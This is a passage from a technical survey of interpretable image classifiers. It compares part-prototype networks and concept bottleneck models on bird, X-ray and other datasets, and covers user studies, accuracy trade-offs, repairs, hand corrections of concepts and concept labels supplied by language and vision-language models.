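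Carmichael and colleagues also worked out how to draw the highlights correctly, by tracing each grid cell back to the pixels in its receptive field. To compare the two kinds of highlight, they started from a random image and restored the photograph's pixels in the order of importance each highlight gave, until the prototype's original score returned. In a network with small receptive fields, covering 9.7% of the image on average, they had to restore 13.0% of the pixels with the corrected map and 84.1% with ProtoPNet's method. Redrawing the highlights doesn't change the network's accuracy because the network stays the same. But it doesn't help much when the receptive field is the whole image, because the correct highlight is then the whole photograph.

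### Tests with people

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, with 50 for each combination of method and task. Participants judged predictions on bird photographs without seeing the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

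In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped participants distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, people picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps for ordinary black-box networks. This counts against the view that built-in explanations are more useful than ones added afterwards. However, on wrongly classified photographs, people scored 26.4%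 with Grad-CAM, close to guessing. The study did not test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on those photographs.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no statistically significant relation to ProtoPNet's.

Kim and colleagues then asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. Both figures are larger than ProtoPNet's accuracy loss against a matched baseline in the original and TesNet experiments. People seem willing to give up some accuracy for explanations even when the explanations do little to help them catch mistakes.

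Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, for hiding the networks' scores, and for using ProtoPNet's misleading boxes. They replaced the boxes with an outline of the most active area and had workers choose between pairs of examples, or answer "both" or "none". They tested six part-prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on images of birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. The six included SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet that discourages prototypes from resembling one another.

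| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and matching patch similar | People guessed the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Most prototypes made sense to people on their own, but people saw a similarity in fewer than half of the matches, even for TesNet. So a person may approve of every prototype and still not follow the comparison that produced the score.

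The high figures in the last column are less reassuring than they look. Davoodi and colleagues showed each of the ten top prototypes with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could often have found the answer by comparing the numbers without looking at the pictures. They also left out every image for which those ten prototypes didn't lead to the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPool on birds, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions.

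Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal classes with just one prototype per class, although the matches looked very unlike the prototypes. This is possible because a photograph only has to be closer to the prototype of its own class than to the others, even if a person wouldn't see the resemblance.

### Do accuracy and interpretability rise together?

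A more hopeful result comes from Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They used CUB's 15 labelled body parts to score prototypes automatically. For every test photograph of a prototype's own species, they drew a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the best match and noted which body parts lay inside. From this they calculated two scores:

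- Consistency = the share of prototypes for which the same body part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs
- Stability = the share of photographs in which the body parts in the box stay the same after the addition of random noise, averaged over all prototypes

With a ResNet-34 backbone, the more accurate networks generally did better on both:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
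|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |
| Unconstrained baseline | – | – | 82.3% |

The pattern was similar on four other backbones. Huang and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with more consistent prototypes, and that its prototypes became more consistent during training. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability needn't conflict.

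Another explanation is that accuracy, consistency and stability all depend on better features. A better backbone should then improve all three, but the paper's own results don't fit this well. ProtoPNet was most consistent with VGG-19 (31.6%), where its accuracy was 78.0%, and least consistent with ResNet-34, where its accuracy was higher. ProtoPool scored 85.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist's nature photographs, against 81.5% with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. Its consistency hardly changed (34.6% against 35.7%), and its stability was much lower (45.8% against 58.4%). Deformable ProtoPNet also gained accuracy with iNaturalist pretraining but lost consistency and stability.

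More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two examples in which a plain ProtoPNet with the strong DINOv2 backbone highlighted mostly background. *OPAL* (2026) reports that removing two parts of its method left accuracy intact but markedly reduced consistency and stability.

The correlation in the table therefore probably comes more from the design of the prototype layer than from the features. Later designs match patches to prototypes in better ways, which can improve both accuracy and consistency. Huang and colleagues, for example, took the inner product from TesNet. If the design matters more, high accuracy obtained with a better backbone is weak evidence about the prototypes.

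It's also doubtful how much the two scores say about interpretability. They check whether the box lands on the same body part, not whether the match looks right or whether the pixels in the box produced the score. TesNet was more than three times as consistent as ProtoPNet, yet the workers of Davoodi and colleagues found its matches similar only slightly more often, 43.0% of the time against 40.4%. ProtoPool was twice as consistent as ProtoPNet and did worse with people. (The backbones and datasets differed, so this comparison is rough.)

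### What the repairs cost

Several of these groups tried to fix the problems they had found, and the price in accuracy varied enormously.

| Repair | Backbone | Improvement | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial noise (Hoffmann and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Moved matches: 93% → 27% of photographs | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Training on randomly compressed images (Hoffmann and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Scores less sensitive to compression | 79.6% | 77.7% |
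| Smaller receptive field (Carmichael and colleagues) | VGG-16 | Share of image seen: 52.5% → 15.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| Training with hidden regions (Sacha and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Score lost to changes outside the box: 23.7% → 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Better alignment and scoring (Huang and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Consistency: 52.9% → 70.6% | 82.3% | 84.0% |

Training against deliberate noise lowered accuracy by about 21 points, far more than any other protection, and protected the network only partly. Ordinary networks usually lose accuracy from this kind of training too, so not all of the loss should be attributed to prototypes.

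Carmichael and colleagues shrank the receptive field by stopping the backbone at an earlier layer. With three VGG networks, stopping one stage earlier cut the receptive field to about a third of its size and lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.4 points. Their claim that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy is relative to other prototype networks. Their most accurate version, at 81.8%, has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so it doesn't solve the original problem.

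Sacha and colleagues trained the network to rely less on distant pixels without changing its receptive field. They passed each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images. For TesNet the rectangles were enough, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.6%. The penalty lengthens training by about 40%, and its highest setting reduced ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%.

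Carmichael and colleagues note that the network in the last row of the table skips prototype projection, so its accuracy gain does not account for any loss that projection would have caused.

Two newer repairs address other faults. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes different parts, such as a wing and a leg, but accuracy on synthetic birds fell as the number of splits grew. *Beyond Patches* (2025) tests whether the decision depends on the parts the network ranks as most important by removing the top three and measuring the drop in accuracy. On real birds the drop was only 4.9%, so the network could do almost as well without them. Adding a module that extracts a small set of concepts from the parts raised the drop to 55.6%, with little effect on accuracy when no parts were removed.

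## How much accuracy do concept bottleneck models lose with human-labelled concepts?

People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and label them in the training images, so nobody has to work out from pictures what each concept stands for, as they would with a prototype. In tests from 2020, CBMs were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than a standard network on bird images and slightly more accurate on knee X-rays. Later variants have equalled or beaten unconstrained networks on bird images, but those unconstrained networks were weak. The loss can exceed 60 points when the concepts don't distinguish the classes and the model passes only yes-or-no concept values to its classifier.

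### How a CBM works

A CBM predicts a class as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a class. Koh and colleagues made g by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have k outputs. For birds, they used an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet, with k = 112. Their f was a single linear layer, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the concept scores.

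Every training image needs a class label y and k concept labels c₁ to cₖ. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive g's predictions.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
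- Joint: g and f learn together, by minimising the following loss over all training images.

joint loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y penalizes errors in the predicted class, L_C penalizes errors in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalties. With λ = 0, the model is a standard network that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the highest class accuracy among the settings that still predicted the concepts well.

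The sequential and joint versions pass on soft concepts as logits, which are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function would convert into probabilities. A hard CBM passes on only a yes or no for each concept.

### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested their models on bird classification using CUB's class-level concept labels. Their second dataset, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), had 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The models predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. Errors on X-rays are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), which measure the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

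| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: gap (points) | Birds: wrong concepts | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: error in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 6.5 | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 6.8 | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 2.4 | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | – | – | 0.441 | – |

On bird images, the joint CBM made 14% more mistakes than the standard network, and the sequential one made 39% more. The standard network seems to be a sound baseline, since Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, trained the same backbone separately and reached 82.7%. But the standard network did not use the concept labels, which are extra training data. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict species and concepts side by side, with no bottleneck between them, and it reached 83.8% accuracy. The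 joint CBM was 3.7 points less accurate than that network.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) also found joint training the most accurate in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. With a VGG-16 backbone, their joint CBM scored 78.8% on birds, the independent one 77.5% and the sequential one 75.4%. They did not train an unconstrained network for comparison.

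On X-rays, the sequential and joint CBMs had about 5% less error than the standard network. The independent CBM's advantage was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The sequential CBM also needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the standard network. On birds, the CBMs showed no similar reduction in the images needed, although the joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard network when images were scarce.

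Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a bottleneck might help. They analysed a simple case in which all relationships are linear, the two parts train independently, and the number of training examples grows without limit. Excess error here means error beyond what noise makes unavoidable:

excess error of CBM / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

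The input has d numbers, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the final label and the concepts. If d is 100 times the number of concepts and σ_C² is a quarter of σ_Y², the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.25) / 1.25, or about 0.2. A CBM should therefore do well when a few cleanly labelled concepts determine the answer.

Arthritis grading is close to this ideal because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The concept labels also contain some extra information about the grade, because radiologists scored most of the concepts only for patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset sets them to zero for everyone else. The X-ray result is valid, but few image tasks have concepts that fit the answer so well.

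A CBM can also be more accurate than a standard network when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the joint CBM reached 51.8%. Many species share each concept, so the concepts were less strongly associated with any one background. The test was deliberately extreme, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

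### Why a bottleneck can cost accuracy

Suppose a dataset has 25 photographs each of northern cardinals, summer tanagers, American crows and fish crows, and the only concept is whether the bird is red. The cardinals and tanagers are red and the crows are not. A classifier given only the true value of this concept can't tell the two red species apart or the two crow species apart, so it can get at most 25 of the 50 red birds and 25 of the 50 crows right. Its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however good the backbone is. Replacing this concept with one that identifies a single species wouldn't raise the limit, because the classifier would get those 25 photographs right and at most 25 of the other 75.

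If classes are equally common and every image of a class has the same concept values, the highest possible accuracy is the number of distinct concept patterns divided by the number of classes. With k yes-or-no concepts there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, so telling 200 bird species apart requires at least 8 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in CUB.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how complete a set of concepts is with a score between 0 and 1:

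C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is the information the concepts give about the class, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the image give about it together. In the example above, it takes 2 bits to identify one of four equally common species. The concept supplies 1 bit, so C is 0.5 if the photograph is clear enough to identify the species. On CUB, Havasi and colleagues found that C reached 1 as they added concepts.

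Real concept sets can be much less complete. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested CBMs on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes of objects and animals and 40 concepts. The concepts are coarse parts that many classes share, and a classifier given the true values of all 40 got only about 12% of images right.

Even a complete set of concepts can reduce accuracy, because the model has to predict the concepts, and a standard CBM predicts each one separately. For example, a blurred photograph might show an animal that has either fur or scales, with a probability of 50% for each. If a hard CBM picks the two values separately, it will pick both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, although no such animal exists. A soft CBM can learn that two scores of 50% mean "one or the other", but a hard CBM loses this information because it passes on only the values it picked.

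Independent training is a further disadvantage because the two parts of the model can't adapt to each other while they learn (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025).

### Four variants and their accuracy on birds

The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, gives each concept more room. For every image and every concept, the network computes two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and from these a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture:

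concept vector = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

With 16 numbers per vector, a CEM for birds passes on 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The vectors depend on the image, so two photographs with identical concept values can still produce different vectors. The 50% limit in the four-bird example therefore doesn't apply to a CEM. The same dependence on the image also allows concept leakage, in which the vectors carry class information that the true concept values don't contain.

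On CUB, with a ResNet-34 backbone, the concept embedding model (CEM) reached 77.1% accuracy, against 73.0% for a soft CBM and 73.4% for an unconstrained network of the same size. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the CEM with only 28 of the 112 concepts, chosen at random, it still reached 76.8%, so its accuracy evidently depended very little on having the full set.

The other variants keep hard concepts and try to predict them better. Havasi and colleagues first built a plain hard CBM, which draws yes-or-no concept values at random according to the predicted probabilities, predicts the species from them, and averages the result over 200 draws. Their autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the values already drawn. For example, once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. This raised species accuracy on birds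 from 79.5% to 81.7%, and the share of photographs with all 112 concepts correct from 68.0% to 81.4%.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts in sequence, took 15 times as long as the other types to process the test images. Their stochastic CBM predicts all the logits at once, as a multivariate normal distribution with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. The covariance measures how strongly the two tend to rise and fall together, and can be the same for the whole dataset (global) or different for each image (amortized). On birds, the amortized version scored 69.9% and the global one 68.2%, against 67.7% for a plain hard CBM.

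*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the covariances with a hidden category for each image and treats the concepts as independent within each category. This design matched or beat the accuracy of the models it was tested against.

The table sets the four papers' results on birds side by side. Differences in backbone and training make it unsafe to compare across columns.

| Model | Havasi and colleagues | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Alshami and colleagues |
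|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 72.8–82.7% | 73.0% | – | 70% |
| Hard CBM | 79.5% | 67.1% | 67.7% | – |
| CEM | – | 77.1% | 69.6% | 73% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 81.7% | – | 69.2% | 72% |
| Stochastic CBM (amortized) | – | – | 69.9% | 73% |
| Unconstrained network | – | 73.4% | – | 73% |

The accuracy of a hard or autoregressive CBM varies by about 12 points between papers, far more than the variants differ from one another in the two most recent papers. The range for soft CBMs in the first column comes from different training schemes and values of λ. Havasi and colleagues gave their hard models a two-layer class predictor and their soft models a linear one, so that column isn't a pure comparison of hard and soft concepts.

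Only two of the papers include an unconstrained network. The CEM beat it by 3.7 points in one and tied with it in the other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that a CEM doesn't have to compromise between accuracy and interpretability, but both unconstrained baselines are about 9 points below the standard network of Koh and colleagues. The different backbones probably aren't the main reason, because the unconstrained ResNet-34 of Chen and colleagues reached 82.3% on cropped photographs. Cropping raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by about 5 points, so it probably explains only part of the difference. A better-trained baseline might well have beaten the CEM.

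The evidence for the autoregressive CBM is stronger. Havasi and colleagues used the same data preparation and backbone as Koh and colleagues, whose standard network reached 82.5%, so the gap appears to be about 1 point. But this compares results across papers, and the same joint CBM, with λ = 0.01, scored 80.1% in one and 82.1% in the other. The true gap could easily be 3 points or zero.

### What happens when concepts are missing

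CUB is an easy case because its concepts are complete. Alshami and colleagues ran the same models, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on PartImageNet and on Pascal-Part, which has about four times as many concepts as classes.

| Model | PartImageNet | Gap (points) | Pascal-Part | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 71% | 6 | 80% | 9 |
| CEM | 75% | 2 | 81% | 8 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 9% | 68 | 58% | 31 |
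| Stochastic CBM (amortized) | 10% | 67 | 70% | 19 |
| Stochastic CBM (global) | 10% | 67 | 52% | 37 |
| Unconstrained network | 77% | – | 89% | – |

On PartImageNet, the hard models came close to 12%, the highest class accuracy possible with true concept values. They predicted 98% of the concepts correctly, so better concept prediction could hardly have helped. The soft CBM and the CEM had similar concept accuracy but reached more than 70% class accuracy. Most of that class accuracy must come from leakage, which is information beyond the true concept values. Every model in the table lost at least 8 points on Pascal-Part despite its many concepts, so the number of concepts is evidently a poor guide to whether they are good enough.

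Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately created a similar shortage with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They defined 256 classes by combining eight yes-or-no attributes, but gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Each concept pattern therefore covers four classes, which would limit accuracy to 25% if the four were equally common. The real limit is probably a little higher because some combinations are more common. The hard CBM scored 24.2%, the soft CBM 25.1%, the unconstrained network 26.8% and the CEM 30.6%. The CEM presumably beat the unconstrained network because it was trained with the concept labels, which specify most of what defines a class, and the unconstrained network was not.

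Another remedy for missing concepts is a side channel, a set of extra unnamed variables that the class predictor receives along with the concepts. When Havasi and colleagues trained hard CBMs on only some of the bird concepts, adding a side channel of 100 binary variables raised the models' accuracy to that of a soft joint CBM.

With a side channel, part of the decision no longer has a readable explanation. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose a training penalty that makes the model rely less on its side channel. Havasi and colleagues instead let the user leave out the side channel when a prediction must use only the concepts, and accuracy then returns to what the named concepts can support.

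### Correcting concepts by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated a person's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's concept labels and then using f to compute a new prediction. A soft CBM has no obvious logit for "yes" or "no", so they set each corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". For the bird images, they corrected related concepts together in 28 groups, such as all the wing colours.

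On X-rays, correcting 2 of the 10 concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, a change much larger than any difference between the training schemes. On birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after Koh and colleagues corrected several groups of concepts, in random order.

The models that were most accurate without concept corrections did not gain the most from them. On bird images, the independent CBM benefited most from corrections, and the joint CBM did not improve. The joint CBM's label predictor, f, was trained on the scores produced by its concept predictor, g, and corrected values differ from those scores. When Koh and colleagues connected f to probabilities instead of logits, corrections to the joint CBM worked better, but its accuracy without them fell from 80.1% to 77.6%. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections made soft joint CBMs worse, while their autoregressive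 CBM performed best among the models they corrected.

The order in which the person checks concepts also matters. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a selection policy that halves the error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. A simple policy is to start with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Stochastic CBMs gain more from each correction because correcting one concept also changes the related ones. Suppose the model gives "mainly yellow" a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and "yellow crown" a logit of −0.5 (38%). The user says that the bird is mainly yellow, and the model raises the first logit by 2, to +1. The second logit changes by this amount multiplied by the covariance of the two concepts and divided by the variance of the first. If the covariance is 0.8 and the variance is 1, the second logit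 rises by 1.6 to 1.1, and the probability of a yellow crown becomes 75%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that stochastic CBMs gained more than the other types from the first few corrections, both on birds and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends this approach to unnamed variables, so that a correction also updates the information missing from the concept set.

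Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that CEMs responded poorly to corrections, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they responded well, probably because the models were trained differently. The original CEM training procedure replaces a quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values to prepare the model for corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left this step out so that no model had special preparation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also simulated a user who enters wrong values. Their CEM withstood a few such mistakes, while the accuracy of soft and hard CBMs fell quickly.

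The gains on birds are inflated because the "true" values in these simulations are class-level labels. They come from a table with one row per species, so supplying them reveals part of the answer. In principle, 8 well-chosen yes-or-no values can identify one of 200 species. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive CBM predicted all 112 concepts correctly on 81.4% of photographs and the species correctly on 81.7%, which shows how closely the two tasks coincide.

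Koh and colleagues say their results on birds are optimistic because they assume that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one set of concept values, although they look quite different. A user who described a female mallard accurately could therefore make the model less likely to identify it correctly.

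This problem may be common. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, the crowd workers' labels for individual photographs match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues match the class-level labels about 97% of the time, so a layperson who entered what they saw would often replace a value that matched the training labels with one that didn't. The X-ray labels describe individual knees, so the gain on X-rays is better evidence that corrections can help, though Koh and colleagues did not test this with radiologists using the model.

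## What do concept labels cost, and can other models supply them?

CUB labels 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million concept labels in total. Few datasets are labelled in this much detail, so from 2022 onwards researchers began to take concepts from language models and concept labels from vision-language models. On birds and on ImageNet, the accuracy of the resulting CBMs is often within a few points of an unconstrained baseline. But many of their concept predictions are wrong, and the CBMs' accuracy partly depends on how many concepts each decision may use.

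### The size of the job

The crowd workers who labelled CUB answered 28 questions per photograph, or about 330,000 in all. This is far fewer than the 3.7 million attribute labels they produced, because one answer could settle many attributes, such as 15 for belly colour. At ten seconds per answer, the work would take about 900 hours. Class-level labels can take much less work. Most CBM papers use a version with 112 values for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in total, which a bird expert could in principle fill in from a field guide.

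Labeling medical concepts usually requires specialists, and medical datasets tend to be smaller. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets in 123 CBM papers since 2020 and found CUB in 72.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Concepts | Images × concepts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 3,677,856 | 72 |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 155,040 | 15 |
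| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 14,154 | 10 |
| OAI | Severity of arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 363,690 | 6 |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 1,400 | 4 |

At ten seconds per label, labeling SkinCon would take experts about 430 hours, or 8 minutes per image, though an expert who only ticked the concepts present would be faster. The total for OAI's knee X-rays is too high, because radiologists didn't score every concept for every patient. Skirzyński and colleagues write that a task with m concepts takes m times as much work to annotate. Grouping the questions, as CUB did, can reduce that work, but every concept that needs a separate look at the image still adds to it.

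Part-prototype networks don't need concept labels because they train on class labels alone. But their prototypes are unnamed, so a ProtoPNet user has to work out what each of 2,000 pictures of bird parts stands for. Naming them takes much less work than labelling CUB, but checking them is harder. In the tests by Davoodi and colleagues, people saw a similarity in fewer than half of the matches, so a name that suits a prototype may not suit the patches that the network matches to it. Concept labels also let researchers measure how often a CBM gets its concepts wrong, which they can't do for a prototype network without collecting extra labels.

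### Replacing the human labels

Human labels define which concepts the model uses and what they mean, and they are used to train the model to detect each concept in an image. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, calls the first role semantics and the second grounding. A language model can write a list of concepts fairly easily. The methods below differ mostly in how they train the model to detect those concepts.

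In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network. For a concept such as "striped", they take images with and without stripes, possibly from another dataset, and find a direction in the network's feature space that separates the two groups. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* explains that this direction can be the difference between the groups' average features or the weights of a linear probe. An image's concept score depends on how far its features lie along that direction, and a linear layer predicts the class from all the scores. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, a text description can replace the example images, because CLIP places text and images in the same space. An optional residual connection acts as a side channel by passing the original features to the final layer as well.

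Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use no labelled concept examples and can start from any backbone:

1. They ask GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For birds, they ask only for the features.
2. They delete long concepts, near-copies of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP doesn't find in the training images.
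3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
4. They train a linear layer on the backbone's features so that each output follows CLIP's scores for one concept. Then they drop the concepts that the layer failed to learn.
5. They train a sparse final layer, in which each class has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

Step 4 needs a measure of how well an output follows CLIP. Let q be the list of the layer's outputs for one concept on all training images, and p the list of CLIP's scores for that concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

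similarity = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each number in the list. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most, since a value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays at 1. A concept survives if its similarity on held-out images is at least 0.45. A full training run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which uses sentences generated by GPT-3 about each class as candidate concepts. A selection step favours sentences that distinguish the classes and differ from those already picked. CLIP's similarity between the image and each sentence serves as the concept score, so only the final layer needs training.

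Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, argue that the concepts predicted by such models often don't match the image. They therefore use Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the parts of an image that match it. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the detector searches that class's training images for them. The authors label a concept as present in an image if the detector is confident enough in a box for it, and they drop concepts that the detector never finds. They then train a concept layer on these labels in the usual way. Some of the training images are cropped to a single box, to teach the model what that one concept looks like.

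These labels have their own weakness, because the detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "red crown" isn't on a species' list, all photographs of that species are labelled "no" for it, even where the crown is plainly red. The labels therefore carry some information about the class that the detector didn't get from the image.

### Accuracy against each method's baseline

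The table rows marked "2023 paper" come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who copied the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from the original paper and used the same backbone. The other rows come from *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PS-CBM, reruns the older methods on a frozen CLIP ResNet-50 and compares them with a linear probe.

| Method | Results from | Birds: baseline | Birds: CBM | ImageNet: baseline | ImageNet: CBM |
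|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (2022) | 2023 paper | 76.7% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | 2023 paper | 76.7% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | 2026 rerun | 67.4% | 58.6% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| LaBo (2022) | 2026 rerun | 67.4% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | 2026 rerun | 67.4% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| PS-CBM (2026) | 2026 paper | 67.4% | 70.1% | 72.6% | 74.0% |

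The post-hoc CBM lost 17 points on birds, even though it used CUB's human-made concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their method doesn't sacrifice performance, but that claim must refer to the version with the residual connection. Oikarinen and colleagues left that version out because part of its decision has no readable explanation.

The label-free CBM's accuracy on birds is 74.3% in some papers and 58.6% in others because the backbones differ, as its two rows show. Oikarinen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the 200 species, while the rerun used general-purpose CLIP features. The accuracy gap was 2.4 points with the ResNet-18 and 8.8 with CLIP. The method is "label-free" only in that it needs no concept labels, and it works much better when the backbone has already been trained on class labels.

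Some of the label-free CBM's accuracy loss comes from its sparse final layer rather than the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a sparse layer directly on the backbone's features, with the same 25 to 35 weights per class. That layer reached 74.4% on ImageNet, so sparsity accounts for 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gap and the concepts for the other 2.4. On Places365, the sparse layer scored 38.5% without concepts and 43.7% with them, compared with 48.6% for an unrestricted layer.

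LaBo nearly equalled the probe in the rerun, consistent with Yang and colleagues' original claim that the two are comparable given enough training data. Sentences about a class evidently help most when there are few images of it, since Yang and colleagues found LaBo 11.7% more accurate than the probe with one training image per class, averaged over 11 datasets.

PS-CBM beat the probe on both datasets, although a probe could in principle learn the same function, because a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier is still a linear function of the features. The concept labels probably guided the training towards a better function. The probe is also a low baseline for birds, since the standard network of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5% in 2020 with end-to-end training.

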